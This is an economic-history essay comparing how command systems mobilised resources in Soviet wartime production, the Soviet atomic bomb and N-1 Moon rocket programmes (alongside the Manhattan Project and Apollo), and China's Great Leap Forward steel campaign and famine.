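Harrison has changed his mind about how much planning contributed to this. In 1988 he emphasised that by the end of 1942 the leadership had limited recruitment and put one body, the Operations Bureau, in charge of economic priorities. Ten years later he wrote that the economy was more planned in 1943 mainly because the military situation had improved and aid was arriving. The leaders had understood since the winter of 1941 that they needed to revive civilian industry but could do little about it while the army was retreating, which supports his later view.

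The United States sent most of the aid, under the Lend-Lease programme, and Britain sent some. The aid added about 5 percent to Soviet resources in 1942 and 10 percent in 1943 and 1944. It mattered more than these percentages suggest, because civilians were living on so little. Without the 19 billion roubles of net imports in 1943, and with defence spending unchanged, civilian uses would have been 72 billion roubles instead of 91 billion, slightly less than in 1942. The country would have faced a second year as bad as the one it had barely survived. In practice the leadership would probably have cut defence as well, leaving the army weaker as it began to push the Germans back.

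Soviet factories made most of the army's weapons but were poor at supplying what it needed to move and communicate. American trucks and tinned food kept the army moving as it advanced west, and the United States also shipped radios, field telephones and a million miles of telephone cable. Soviet planners had neglected communications for years in favour of steel and cement.

Allied aid can't explain how the Soviet Union survived the first year and a half of the war, because the largest deliveries came after the victory at Stalingrad. Aid was also not enough by itself. Harrison points out that sub-Saharan Africa has received aid worth about 5 percent of its income in recent years, with very mixed results. The Soviet Union had the railways, factories and administration to put its aid to use.

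### Command in other countries

All the main powers directed war production by government order. An article by Harrison compares the peak share of net national product that each devoted to the war. Its Soviet figures are out of date, so the Soviet row below uses his 1998 accounts, with depreciation deducted to match the other countries' figures.

| Peak share of net national product | All resources used for war | Paid for from the country's own output |
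|---|---|---|
| United States | 47% | 54% |
| Britain | 57% | 47% |
| Germany | 76% | 60% |
| Soviet Union | 65% | 60% |

The American figure is higher in the second column because the United States gave so much away. The Soviet shares are at prewar prices and the others at current prices, so small differences mean little. Even so, the Soviet Union does not stand out. Britain rationed labour, materials and most consumer goods, and was also a shortage economy for a few years. The United States used lighter controls, and its household consumption kept rising.

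The American build-up was also faster. Harrison fits an S-shaped curve to each country's war production:

*y* = *k* / (1 + *e*^(*a* + *bt*))

Here *y* is output as a fraction of its wartime peak, *t* is time in years, *k* is the ceiling that output approaches, and *a* shifts the curve earlier or later. The size of *b*, which is negative, determines how steeply output climbs. It is 1.80 for the United States, 1.32 for the Soviet Union and 1.01 for Britain. At those rates, output takes about 2.4 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of its ceiling in the United States, 3.3 years in the Soviet Union and 4.4 years in Britain. Harrison doesn't think these differences are large. The Soviet Union was also losing territory while it expanded production, whereas the United States had spare workers and factories and no enemy on its soil. The results at least give no sign that a permanent command economy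 converts to war faster than a market economy whose government starts giving orders.

Only Germany was clearly slow. Its output of munitions per worker fell by a quarter between 1939 and 1941, even though Hitler was demanding more weapons. Harrison looks for a Soviet advantage in prewar industry, natural resources, labour and mobilization planning, and finds none large enough to explain the gap. By one estimate, a Soviet industrial worker produced at most 40 percent as much as a German one before the war. Harrison concludes that mass production made the difference. He argues by elimination, so his conclusion depends on whether he has considered all the alternatives.

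Germany and the Soviet Union both had large procurement bureaucracies that gave their armies what they asked for. German officers wanted many specialised weapons with the latest improvements, while Soviet officers accepted fewer models in return for larger numbers. Harrison therefore attributes this part of the difference to "policy, not system". The system did matter inside the factories. Stalin's government had spent a decade breaking skilled craftsmen's resistance to mass production, whereas the Nazis courted skilled workers and still had half a million engineering apprentices late in the war.

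German leaders also badly underestimated their opponent, and their occupation policy gave Soviet citizens a reason to keep fighting. Harrison treats economic collapse as the sum of many private decisions. People who expect defeat may stop working for the state and start stealing from it, especially if they hope the enemy will let them keep what they take. In 1941 some Soviet citizens hoped that the Germans would return land to farmers or give their nations independence. But the Germans came to enslave and exterminate, so these people had little to gain by changing sides, and Stalin's police made it very dangerous to try.

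Prewar preparation doesn't clearly favour the Soviet approach either. Britain and America put more emphasis on civilian industry that could convert quickly, and so avoided building huge stocks of weapons that were obsolete before they were used. The Soviet stocks were expensive and failed to deter Germany. But the sea separated Britain and America from the German army, which gave them time to convert.

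The best evidence for the command system is that the Soviet Union survived the war despite being poor. Farming employed 57 percent of its workers, compared with 6 percent in Britain, and people in a poor country have less to give up before they starve. Harrison notes that every other relatively poor country that came under serious attack in the two world wars was defeated, either at once or after its economy had disintegrated. Imperial Russia was one of them, and it faced a much smaller part of Germany's strength. But the country had also industrialised between the wars, and in the second it had stronger allies and an enemy to whom it could hardly surrender. With only one such survivor to study, historians can't say how much of the difference was due to command.

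## The Soviet atomic bomb and the race to the Moon

On 20 August 1945, two weeks after an American atomic bomb destroyed Hiroshima, Stalin created a Special Committee to build a Soviet bomb. The war had killed 26 or 27 million Soviet citizens and ruined the west of the country, yet Soviet scientists exploded their first bomb on 29 August 1949. In the 1960s the Soviet Union also tried to land a cosmonaut on the Moon, but all four launches of its Moon rocket, the N-1, failed.

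### A committee that could overrule everyone

The historian David Holloway estimates that about 1,000 people or fewer were working on the Soviet bomb in early 1945 (*David Holloway's Interview*, National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018). After Hiroshima, the bomb was referred to as "Problem Number One" in internal documents, and in January 1946 Stalin told the project's scientific director, the physicist Igor Kurchatov, to spare no expense.

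Lavrenty Beria, who also oversaw the secret police, chaired the Special Committee. According to Artemov (2020), in *Слагаемые успеха советского Атомного проекта*, the committee answered only to Stalin and could give orders to every other Party and government body, none of which could interfere in its work. Its executive arm, the First Chief Directorate, ran the main plants and laboratories, where security service officers watched the managers and reported to Beria personally. Between September 1945 and August 1949 the government issued more than 1,000 decrees on the project. Stalin signed nearly all of them, but he can't have studied each one.

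When ministers objected that an order would wreck their own plans, the committee's staff usually noted the objection and asked Stalin to sign anyway. Sometimes they didn't consult the ministry at all. In September 1948 the First Chief Directorate wanted a site in Novosibirsk for a uranium metal plant. The ministry for cars and tractors had already spent 60 million roubles there on a car factory. The ministry had to hand over the site and all the buildings within a month, and nobody had warned its leaders.

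Suppliers received the atomic project's orders on forms with a red stripe across the page, according to Artemov's *Мобилизация и конкуренция в советском атомном проекте* (2019). They knew they could go to prison for failing to deliver. Planners entered the project's requests for metal, fuel and equipment into the material balances automatically, and builders could start work without an approved design or budget.

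Documents declassified since the 1990s show that little of this went through the national plan. Artemov, in *Атомный проект в системе народнохозяйственного планирования*, finds that the leadership ran the project by ad hoc orders, and planners then adjusted the national plan to fit. In October 1949 Stalin approved a five-year programme for the atomic industry, which set a target of 153 bombs by the end of 1954 and, from that, targets for uranium, plutonium and construction. Nobody reconciled it with the national five-year plan, and only Stalin and the committee's members knew its figures. Suppliers had to meet the project's requests as they arrived, sometimes without extra resources. By 1954 the country had about 150 bombs, unusually close to the target for a Soviet plan.

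Artemov concludes that this way of working disrupted the rest of the economy, but that the project could not have got its resources otherwise. He illustrates the disruption but doesn't estimate how much output the economy lost. The bomb was exceptional even among weapons, since planners did fit production of other arms into the national plan.

The committee's members also ran the wider economy, which gave them some reason to limit the project's demands. In July 1953, after Beria's arrest, one of the project's managers complained that Beria had refused requests for new construction and told them to keep within the five-year plan. The complaint may be unfair, since it was made at a meeting called to denounce Beria, but it would have been an odd one to invent if he had never refused the project anything.

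### Uranium, builders and closed towns

Stalin could seize a car factory in a month, but the Soviet Union had hardly any uranium in 1945. Chernyshev (2025), a review from the main Russian weapons laboratory, puts Soviet production at 2 tonnes of ore in concentrates in 1944 and 7 tonnes in 1945. The first experimental reactor needed almost 48 tonnes of uranium metal and oxide, and the first reactor for making plutonium needed 150.

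Soviet search teams found about 100 tonnes of uranium oxide in Germany in 1945. Kurchatov told Yulii Khariton, the bomb's chief designer, that this had saved a year, according to Holloway, or several years, according to Chernyshev. Large uranium deposits in East Germany then supplied much of what the project needed. By 1949 about 73 percent of the Soviet Union's natural uranium had come from Germany and Czechoslovakia.

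Geologists were meanwhile searching the Soviet Union for uranium, and the committee punished them when they found too little. In 1949 it accused the geology ministry of "political and organisational errors". The minister and his first deputy lost their posts, and several specialists went on trial for supposedly misdirecting the search deliberately.

Estimates of the workforce differ by a factor of ten, mainly because they count different people.

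| Source | Date | People | Who is counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artemov | Early 1950s | 595,000 | 145,000 staff, 190,000 uranium workers in Eastern Europe and 260,000 builders |
| Holloway | 1951 | Over 600,000 | Much the same groups |
| Artemov and Vodichev | Mid-1950s | Over 700,000 | The nuclear industry and its builders |
| Chernyshev | 1951 | 63,208 | People who "worked on the Atomic Project", probably only its core staff |

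The mid-1950s figure comes from a book by the historian N. V. Melnikova, reviewed in *Staffing and Recruiting in the USSR Nuclear Project* (Artemov and Vodichev, 2023). None of these totals includes all the workers at supplying factories. They also cover an industry that was already producing bombs in series, so they overstate the effort behind the first one.

The interior ministry's builders included prisoners, soldiers in construction units, and free workers, most of them former prisoners. In the Urals, 45,000 people built the main plutonium plant with very little machinery. The most secret plants and the weapons laboratory stood in closed towns, which outsiders could not enter. Managers filled jobs there by offering better pay and housing, backed by mobilisation orders. Melnikova found that many people evaded these orders without being punished, partly because managers thought volunteers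 worked harder.

Haste also harmed workers' health. Chernyshev reports that hundreds of people at the plutonium plant received very high doses of radiation, half of them girls and young women. The review otherwise celebrates the project, so Chernyshev had little reason to exaggerate this. Holloway (2004), in *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*, likewise blames the haste for environmental damage and neglect of safety.

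The project's spending is harder to measure than its workforce. For 1950–54 the government first planned to invest 20 billion roubles in the atomic industry. A year later it raised the plan to 27 billion, and actual spending was higher still. In the early 1950s the project accounted for up to 4 percent of all investment by ministries and agencies. These figures leave out running costs, which nobody calculated in advance, and investment by suppliers. They also start after the first test, so they don't include the cost of the first bomb.

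### Physics, spies and resources

Soviet physicists were good enough to start on a bomb by themselves. In 1941 Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that sustains an explosive chain reaction. They based the calculation on a paper that Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Britain, had published openly. The German invasion stopped their work before they could publish it.

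Spies then supplied a method that was known to work. In October 1941 a Soviet agent passed on a secret British report concluding that a bomb was feasible. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, later described the plutonium bomb in detail. Pyotr Kapitsa, one of the two scientists on the Special Committee, argued that the country would never catch up by following the Americans. Beria and Kurchatov thought that an independent route would be riskier and slower, and Stalin agreed with them. The first Soviet bomb used the American plutonium design, and Khariton told Holloway that they chose it because they were under pressure to be quick.

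Stolen documents saved Soviet scientists from choosing a design that might not explode, but the scientists still needed plutonium. Engineers had to shut down the first production reactor for a long time because of faults, and enriching uranium proved even harder. The 1949 test took place two years later than originally planned. In a report sent out five days before the explosion, CIA analysts still named mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb.

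Holloway thinks Soviet physicists would have built a bomb without the spies, but more slowly. Chernyshev argues that intelligence mattered most up to 1945 and the country's own efforts after that. His weapons laboratory may have an interest in that conclusion, but the uranium figures support it. Even with a complete set of American drawings, the Soviet Union couldn't have built a bomb much earlier, because it didn't have the uranium. Between 1945 and 1949 the slowest work was mining, purifying and irradiating uranium, and the project's unlimited claims on labour and equipment helped most with that work.

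The hydrogen bomb is also evidence that copying wasn't essential. Soviet scientists tested a thermonuclear design of their own in August 1953 and a more powerful two-stage design in November 1955. By then, though, they had the industry and trained workforce built up for the first bomb.

Beria never completely trusted his scientists. Although a nuclear explosion is about as checkable as a target can be, he still wanted an independent witness. After the 1949 explosion, he drove up to a physicist who had watched an American test in 1946 and asked whether it had looked the same.

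### Competition inside the bomb project

The committee often gave the same task to more than one organisation. It built three plants to make bomb material by different methods, because nobody knew which would be cheapest to run. The one that separated uranium with electromagnets was far too expensive, so the committee closed it and gave the buildings to a bomb factory.

It used the same approach for the machines that enriched uranium by gas diffusion. An artillery factory in Gorky and the Kirov works in Leningrad each built 20 machines to their own designs by the end of 1946. The Gorky machines did better in trials and were installed in the first section of the enrichment plant. The Kirov works got new design managers and a rebuilt factory, and its machines won the next trials. The Gorky factory's director, who was also its chief designer, then lost both posts. By 1952 the two factories had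 developed more than 40 designs, of which 17 went into production.

Artemov counts this competition among the main reasons for the project's success, but Asif Siddiqi, a historian of the Soviet space programme, lists a lack of competition among the bomb project's unusual features in *Fighting Each Other* (2014). They may be describing different levels of the project. Until the mid-1950s only one laboratory designed nuclear weapons, so its head had no rival to lobby against, while the committee freely made suppliers compete with each other. All the competitors answered to a judge who could compare their machines and end the contest.

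### Missiles first, satellites second

Sergei Korolev, the engineer behind Sputnik, spent most of his career making missiles. He headed the design bureau OKB-1, near Moscow, and in February 1956 his team fired a missile that carried a live nuclear warhead 1,190 kilometres, the first such test anywhere. A week later Nikita Khrushchev and other leaders visited the bureau, and from then on Korolev could telephone Khrushchev directly.

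His next missile, the R-7, was meant to reach the United States. Early versions took up to 20 hours to prepare for launch, which made them practically useless for a surprise attack but mattered little for launching a satellite. An R-7 launched Sputnik in October 1957, and a modified one carried Yuri Gagarin, the first person in space, in April 1961.

The missile was therefore the priority project behind these successes. The defence industry made almost every part of the early space programme, and the armed forces ran the launch sites and tracking stations. Korolev wanted to explore the planets, but he could work on spacecraft only if it didn't delay his weapons. Sputnik shows that a command economy could build a long-range missile and also use it to launch a satellite, but it is much weaker evidence of how the same economy would manage a huge rocket that the military didn't want.

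### A rocket without a customer

Korolev had been thinking about a much larger rocket since 1956. In June 1960 the government approved one that could put 60 to 80 tonnes into orbit, with an initial version, the N-1, due by 1962. President Kennedy committed the United States to a Moon landing in May 1961, but the Soviet leadership did not approve its own until August 1964.

To get the N-1 rocket approved, Korolev and his colleagues had offered the military "space battle stations" and weapons for destroying satellites, none of which it had asked for. At a meeting in September 1960, the general in charge of buying rockets asked what anyone needed a 75-tonne spaceship for. The government issued several decrees ordering the rocket forces to propose uses for the N-1, but they never produced any requirements. In January 1965, five months after the Moon landing was approved, the defence minister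 told air force officials that the country could not afford flights to the Moon and would not make them.

Siddiqi uses this history to show that the Soviet space program did not have a single central command. The Military-Industrial Commission, which Khrushchev's government set up two months after Sputnik, formally coordinated everything, but its officials knew missiles well and space hardly at all, so they had trouble telling realistic proposals from fanciful ones. Each chief designer ran a bureau that depended on large contracts. Korolev's main rivals, Vladimir Chelomei and Mikhail Yangel, also designed both missiles and space rockets, and each had patrons in the leadership. They promised too much, too soon, and warned that the Americans were ahead. Officials who were afraid of offending a patron often approved several proposals for the same job.

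This was a kind of market in which the state was both buyer and seller. It could give the military a real choice between missiles, but the N-1 had no buyer that knew what it wanted and would insist on getting it.

### The dispute over propellants

Valentin Glushko was the country's leading designer of large rocket engines, and Korolev had relied on him for the R-7. They had known each other since the early 1930s. During Stalin's purges the police forced them to denounce each other, and they later worked in the same prison bureau. By 1960 they disagreed about which propellants the N-1 should burn.

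Korolev wanted liquid oxygen and kerosene, while Glushko wanted nitrogen tetroxide and a fuel called UDMH. The cost figures in this comparison are Korolev's.

| | Liquid oxygen and kerosene | Nitrogen tetroxide and UDMH |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Oxygen must stay below about −183 °C | Keeps in a fuelled rocket |
| Safety | Not toxic | Highly toxic |
| Ignition | Needs an igniter | Ignites on contact |
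| Initial investment | 8.1 million roubles | 18.9 million roubles |
| Cost per launch | 0.25 million roubles | 2 million roubles |
| Use in missiles | Slow to prepare | Ready at short notice |

The main argument for oxygen was efficiency, which engineers measure by how much push a rocket gets from each kilogram of propellant. This depends on the speed of the exhaust, *v*. In a simplified rocket with a single stage, the share of the launch weight that reaches orbit is

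*e*^(−Δ*v*/*v*),

where Δ*v* is the total change of speed the rocket needs. Suppose Δ*v* is 9 kilometres a second. With an exhaust speed of 3 kilometres a second, a 1,000-tonne rocket gets about 50 tonnes into orbit, including its own empty tanks and engines. If the exhaust is 4 percent faster, it gets about 56 tonnes there, or 12 percent more. For a Moon rocket such a gain is worth a lot of trouble.

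Glushko had good reasons too. His last attempt at a large oxygen engine had failed, with one model after another exploding on the test stand. He was also building engines for the new generation of missiles, all of which used his preferred propellants, so one engine could have served both the military and the N-1. Both men cited American practice. Korolev said that 95 percent of American work on rocket engines used liquid oxygen, and Glushko said that the Americans were urgently giving it up for their missiles.

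In July 1962 Khrushchev had Mstislav Keldysh, president of the Academy of Sciences, lead a commission of scientists, engineers and officers to review the design. After two weeks it voted unanimously for Korolev's choice, but Glushko refused to build the engines. Khrushchev invited both men and their wives to his country house to make peace between them, but failed. The work went to Nikolai Kuznetsov, who designed aircraft engines and whose bureau had never flown a rocket engine.

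Beria would hardly have accepted such a refusal, but Glushko kept his position because the military needed his missile engines. He went on lobbying against the N-1 for years. In the mid-1960s he and Chelomei proposed a rival Moon rocket, and the government funded it even though more than 500 organisations were already working on Korolev's. The government did not drop the rival until 1968.

### Four launches

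Kuznetsov's engines were efficient and very advanced but needed a great deal of testing. Glushko's missile engines occupied most of the country's best test site, and Kuznetsov's own facilities came late and were poor. The programme's leaders also decided not to build a stand for firing the whole first stage before a flight.

Saving on a full test stand was dangerous for a stage with 24 engines in the 1962 design and 30 in the finished rocket. If each engine works 99 times out of 100, and failures are independent, all 30 work in only 74 percent of launches (0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74). The N-1 could survive the loss of a few engines if the control system shut them down cleanly. But engines that run well alone can still shake one another's pipes or start a fire that spreads, and without a full stand the engineers could find these problems only in flight.

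Korolev died in January 1966. The N-1 failed in February 1969 and again that July, when it fell back and wrecked its launch pad less than three weeks before Apollo 11 landed on the Moon. It failed again in June 1971 and November 1972. The government suspended the programme in 1974 and put Glushko in charge of Korolev's old bureau, where he soon proposed a family of giant rockets that burned liquid oxygen and kerosene.

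Siddiqi thinks the split of 1962 doomed the N-1. Later events suggest that the choice of propellant alone didn't doom it. The engines Glushko had offered powered the Proton rocket for decades. Kuznetsov's engineers kept improving theirs after the cancellation, and an American company flew two of them successfully in 2013, although an engine from the same stock failed in October 2014 and destroyed its rocket. Either design could probably have worked with enough time and testing. The government divided its best engine builders between the two designs and didn't give the one it had chosen enough time or testing.

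### Two American projects

The United States also built its bomb and its Moon rocket under state direction. General Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that made the first atomic bombs, and could claim the highest priority ratings for materials. Private companies built and operated the plants under government contracts. The project cost about 2 billion dollars and employed some 130,000 people at its peak. It tested a bomb in July 1945, less than three years after Groves took over, without a working design to copy.

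The Soviet project took four years and had a design to work from, but it started in a ruined country with almost no uranium, while the Americans could buy rich ore from the Belgian Congo. The times therefore don't show which system was better at building bombs. The American project showed that a market economy could build a bomb by giving one official sweeping powers over a single project.

Engineers on Apollo, the Moon programme run by the American civilian space agency NASA, also disagreed in 1962 about how to reach the Moon. Wernher von Braun, who led the development of the Saturn V rocket, had favoured a different method from the one NASA's leaders were coming to prefer. That June he accepted theirs and went on building the rocket for it. A month later Glushko refused to make a similar concession. NASA's contractors also fired the complete first stage on the ground before flights, and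 none of the thirteen Saturn V rockets exploded.

NASA also had far more money, but how much more is disputed. In 1989 a Soviet journalist put the cost of the Moon project at 4.5 billion roubles, or about 5 billion dollars at the official exchange rate. That was a fifth of the roughly 25 billion spent on Apollo. But the official rate had little to do with what roubles could buy, and Soviet engineers were cheap at that rate, so the real gap in effort was probably smaller. The alternative is to estimate what the Soviet programme would have cost in the United States. The CIA noted in a study of foreign nuclear programmes that even an accurate estimate of what American technicians would spend may reveal little about what a country with different skills and industries gave up.

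### What the Moon rocket lacked

| | Undivided authority | Proven design to copy | Clear test | Money and facilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet bomb | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nearly unlimited |
| N-1 | No | No | Yes | Limited and divided |
| Manhattan Project | Largely | No | Yes | Ample |
| Apollo | Largely | No | Yes | Ample |

A clear test can't explain why the Soviet bomb succeeded and the Moon program failed, since failure would have been obvious in either project. A proven design wasn't necessary either, because the American bomb and Moon projects both succeeded without one. Having one probably made the first Soviet bomb quicker and safer to attempt, though, and the N-1's engineers had no proven design to follow for their engines.

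The remaining explanations are authority and money, which are difficult to separate. Beria's power lay largely in being able to take resources from others, and Korolev's lack of such power was one reason he had no proper test stand. The Soviet missile programme offers a partial test, because its designers fought just as bitterly. In the late 1960s Chelomei and Yangel competed to build the next generation of intercontinental missiles, and Leonid Brezhnev, who had replaced Khrushchev, couldn't decide between them and paid for both. Siddiqi calls this a waste of billions of roubles, but the armed forces got their missiles. It seems that a project could succeed despite rivalry when a powerful customer wanted the product enough to pay for competing versions. By contrast, when officials asked Marshal Andrei Grechko, defence minister from 1967, to help the Moon programme, he replied that he would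 give them neither people nor money.

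## China's steel campaign of 1958–1960

Unlike the Soviet Moon rocket, China's steel campaign had a leader who would make everyone else give way to it. By 1958 nobody could safely challenge Mao Zedong's authority in the Communist Party, and he made steel central to the Great Leap Forward, a drive to industrialise China within a few years and merge its farms into huge communes. The goal was urgent and easy to measure. According to *Round the Week* (1959), a column in the official English-language magazine Peking Review, Chinese newspapers announced on 1 September 1958 that the country would double its steel output, from 5.35 million tonnes to 10.7 million. At the end of the year, officials reported that they had done it. Over the next three years, tens of millions of people probably died in a famine that the Leap did much to cause.

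Mao declared in Moscow in November 1957 that China would overtake Britain in fifteen years. To make this possible, the government raised investment from 24.9 percent of national income in 1957 to 43.8 percent in 1959 and put most of it into heavy industry (An, Li and Yang, 2001, *China's Great Leap*), even though China could barely feed itself at the time.

### How the furnaces worked

In *Background to the Great Leap Forward in Iron and Steel*, the historian of technology Wagner (2011) describes the original plan for small ironworks as sensible. In 1957 engineers recommended small modern blast furnaces that would supply local needs and put little strain on the railways. But that year the Party demoted or dismissed engineers and economists who warned against its policies. In April 1958 the government called for 13,000 small steelworks. By mid-September it claimed 350,000, most of them probably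 very small traditional furnaces. In late September Mao urged the whole population to make iron and steel, and peasants built the crude structures now known as backyard furnaces.

To run a blast furnace, workers fill a shaft with iron ore and fuel and blow air in near the bottom. The burning fuel heats the ore and removes its oxygen, and molten iron collects at the base. This pig iron is brittle because it contains so much carbon, and steelmakers have to burn most of the carbon out.

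Wagner explains that small traditional furnaces were harder to run than they looked. Skilled ironworkers judged the fire by its sound, smell and colour, which took a long apprenticeship to learn. Most of them lived in poor, isolated districts where production had never stopped, so peasants elsewhere had nobody to teach them. Many peasants also had no ore, so they melted down woks, tools and door fittings, and they burned furniture when they ran out of wood. Small furnaces that burned coal often produced iron with too much sulphur to make usable steel. Charcoal avoided this problem but used up forests.

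By December 1958 the government was quietly winding down the mass campaign. Wagner calls it an almost total failure, but complains that historians confuse the backyard furnaces with small ironworks that did produce something. Some of these ironworks were scaled-down modern plants, and others used traditional furnaces run by people who knew how to operate them.

### What the tonnage counted

In August 1959 Premier Zhou Enlai gave figures for the previous year's pig iron, which Wagner reproduces.

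| Pig iron made in 1958 | Million tonnes |
|---|---|
| Modern plants | 9.5 |
| Small furnaces, suitable for steelmaking | about 4 |
| Small furnaces, unsuitable for steelmaking | 4 to 5 |

About half of the iron the small furnaces made was unfit for making steel, although Zhou thought it would do for simple farm tools. Wagner suspects that much of the iron later found rusting in the countryside was good enough to use but too hard to transport.

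The steel figures have a similar gap. The Shanghai news site SHINE reports that only 8 million tonnes, or 75 percent, of the steel made in 1958 was usable, which implies a reported total very close to the target. Even so, 8 million tonnes was about 50 percent more than in 1957, so the campaign did increase the supply of steel. A former head of the steelmaker Shougang told SHINE that experts put the losses at about 20 billion yuan. At the typical industrial wage of roughly 50 yuan a month, that would have paid some 33 million workers for a year.

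Costs also varied widely between ironworks, though every tonne counted equally towards the total. A survey of 104 small works in 1958, which left out the backyard furnaces, found that a tonne of pig iron cost 250 yuan on average, ranging from 108 yuan at the cheapest works to 852 at the most expensive.

### From the furnace to the field

Fan, Xiong and Zhou (2016), in *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations*, cite an estimate that 41 million people, 21 percent of the farm workforce, left farming between 1957 and 1958. About 17 million of them worked in iron, steel and other heavy industries in the countryside, and 16 million moved to the cities.

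Wagner treats the famine as a separate matter and thinks the backyard furnaces had no major consequences, because that part of the campaign lasted only a couple of months. But those months included the autumn harvest, and the movement of labour went far beyond the furnaces. The cities kept recruiting peasants through 1959 and 1960, and farms also lost workers to huge irrigation projects.

Farmers sowed 134 million hectares with grain in 1957, 128 million in 1958 and only 116 million in 1959. The second drop was partly deliberate. Reported harvests were so large that Mao and his colleagues worried about what to do with the surplus, and Mao proposed resting some of the land.

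Local officials competed to report the highest yields. On 8 June 1958, officials of a commune in Henan claimed a wheat yield of about 15 tonnes per hectare. By 5 September, officials in Guangdong were claiming about 450 tonnes of rice per hectare. China's true average grain yield that year was about 1.6 tonnes per hectare.

Officials had good reason to join in, because Mao promoted enthusiasts and the Party removed cautious leaders, including the head of Henan province. Reports also passed through several levels of government before reaching Beijing, and officials at each level could exaggerate. If village, commune, county and provincial officials each add 20 percent, the final figure is slightly more than double the true one (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07). Sichuan's leaders reported twice their actual output for 1958, and Shandong's reported four times theirs. Of the 22 provinces with figures, Jilin exaggerated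 least, by 13 percent.

Leaders in Beijing knew that some of this was invented. In November 1958 Vice-Premier Tan Zhenlin allowed for exaggeration and estimated the harvest at 425 million tonnes, or 375 million at worst. The actual harvest was about 200 million. Fan and colleagues compare this with economist Canice Prendergast's model, in which workers tell a supervisor what the supervisor wants to hear. A rational supervisor expects this and corrects for it, so decisions are less well informed but not consistently biased in one direction. Tan's correction was far too small, probably because the leaders badly wanted the Leap to be working.

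Between 1955 and 1957 the state set each area's grain deliveries using past yields, but from 1958 it used these expectations of the coming harvest. Grain output fell by 15 percent in 1959, while procurement rose by at least 10 percent. If a harvest falls from 100 to 85 and the state takes 33 instead of 30, the villages keep 52 instead of 70, about a quarter less. The state sold some grain back to villages that ran short, but it also had millions of new city workers to feed.

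Heavy procurement left peasants hungry and less able to work, which reduced the next year's harvest. Output fell by another 16 percent in 1960.

### Dividing up the fall in output

Economists study such a chain with a production function, an equation that relates output to the inputs used. A simple version for grain is

*Q* = *A* × √(*hL* × *S*).

*Q* is the harvest, *L* the number of farm workers, *h* how much work each one can do, *S* the area sown, and *A* everything else, including the weather. If *A* is 100 and the other inputs are 1, the harvest is 100. If a fifth of the workers leave and the sown area shrinks by a tenth, the harvest falls to about 85. If the state then takes so much grain that the remaining workers can do only four-fifths of their usual work, the next harvest falls to about 76, even though no more workers have left.

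Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which makes it possible to divide the fall among its causes. In this invented example, the loss of workers accounts for about 40 percent of the fall, hunger for another 40 percent and the smaller sown area for the rest.

In *The great leap forward*, Li and Yang (2005) estimate from Chinese data that two policies, the diversion of resources from farming to industry and excessive procurement, accounted for 61 percent of the fall in grain output.

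Other causes may explain the remaining 39 percent. The Chinese government blamed the weather, which was bad, but An and colleagues cite earlier research showing that comparable weather in the past hadn't reduced national output nearly as much. They also consider the communal dining halls, where people wasted food after the harvest and had less to eat by planting time. Another possible cause was the loss, in 1958, of the right to leave a collective farm. The economist Justin Lin argued that hard-working members could previously keep others from shirking by threatening to quit.

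### Who died, and where

Estimates of famine deaths between 1959 and 1961 range from 16.5 million to 45 million. Fan and colleagues, whose total is at the low end, estimate about 4.1 million deaths in 1959, 10.1 million in 1960 and 2.1 million in 1961.

The estimates differ partly because so many deaths went unrecorded. In *Demographic Consequences of the Great Leap Forward in China's Provinces* (Peng 1987), the official death rate rises from 10.8 per thousand people in 1957 to 25.4 in 1960, an increase of about 15. But registrars recorded only about 64 percent of deaths between 1958 and 1962. If that share applied in 1960, the true rate was close to 40 per thousand. The increase since 1957 would then be about 29 per thousand if the 1957 records were complete, or about 23 if registrars had missed 36 percent of deaths that year too. Peng also estimates that the crisis prevented or postponed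 some 25 million births.

Death rates varied greatly between provinces. In 1960 Sichuan's death rate was about four and a half times its 1957 level, while the rate in Heilongjiang, in the far north-east, was only 2 percent above its pre-Leap level. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) found that rural death rates were higher in provinces that produced more food per person. It also calculates that the countryside as a whole kept almost three times as much food as it needed to prevent mass starvation, so the famine must have depended on how unevenly that food was distributed.

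They attribute this to procurement that was both progressive, taking a larger share from more productive areas, and inflexible, because officials set the quantities in advance. Suppose planners intend to leave 150 kilograms of grain per person in each of two provinces, and both harvests then fall 20 percent short of expectations.

| Kilograms of grain per person | Fertile province | Poor province |
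|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 300 | 200 |
| Fixed procurement | 150 | 50 |
| Actual harvest | 240 | 160 |
| Left for the villages | 90 | 110 |

If survival takes 100 kilograms, people starve in the fertile province but not in the poor one. Two provinces of equal size would together have just enough grain if some were moved from the poor one to the fertile one. Meng and colleagues estimate that this mechanism explains 32 to 43 percent of famine deaths. Their estimate is compatible with Li and Yang's 61 percent, which is a share of the fall in grain output, not of deaths.

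Fan and colleagues doubt that the system was inherently so rigid. After the Yangtze flooded in 1954, the government cut Hubei province's grain procurement from 1.95 million tonnes to 1.5 million and sent it grain from elsewhere. In every year from 1954 to 1962 except 1959 and 1960, provinces whose harvests fell generally had to deliver less. Fan and colleagues therefore think the state could adjust its demands when leaders knew about a bad harvest, and that leaders didn't know how bad the harvests were in the two worst years of the famine.

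### What Beijing knew

To test this, Fan and colleagues compare decisions by two levels of government. Beijing decided how much grain each province sent to the rest of the country. From 1958, provincial officials decided how much of the remaining grain to sell back to hungry villages, and they did not have to tell Beijing. If only provincial officials responded to the famine, they probably knew something Beijing did not.

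Using data on China's provinces from 1954 to 1966, they estimate an equation of this form for both kinds of decision:

*y*ᵢₜ = Σₛ *β*ₛ (*F*ᵢₜ × *I*ₛ) + *γX*ᵢₜ + *a*ᵢ + *f*ₜ

Here *y*ᵢₜ is the grain that province *i* sent away, or sold back to villages, in year *t*, compared with its 1955–57 average. *F*ᵢₜ is the severity of the famine there. *I*ₛ equals 1 in year *s* and 0 in other years, so *β*ₛ measures how strongly that year's decisions varied with the severity of the famine. *X*ᵢₜ covers other influences, such as population and rainfall. The last two terms remove lasting differences between provinces and changes that affected the whole country. The researchers measured severity in four ways, including death rates and the number of people born in each year who were still alive in 1990.

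By 1959 at the latest, officials in worse-hit provinces were selling more grain back to the villages, but Beijing did not reduce its demands on these provinces until 1961. In 1959 it even tended to take more from provinces whose harvests had fallen most.

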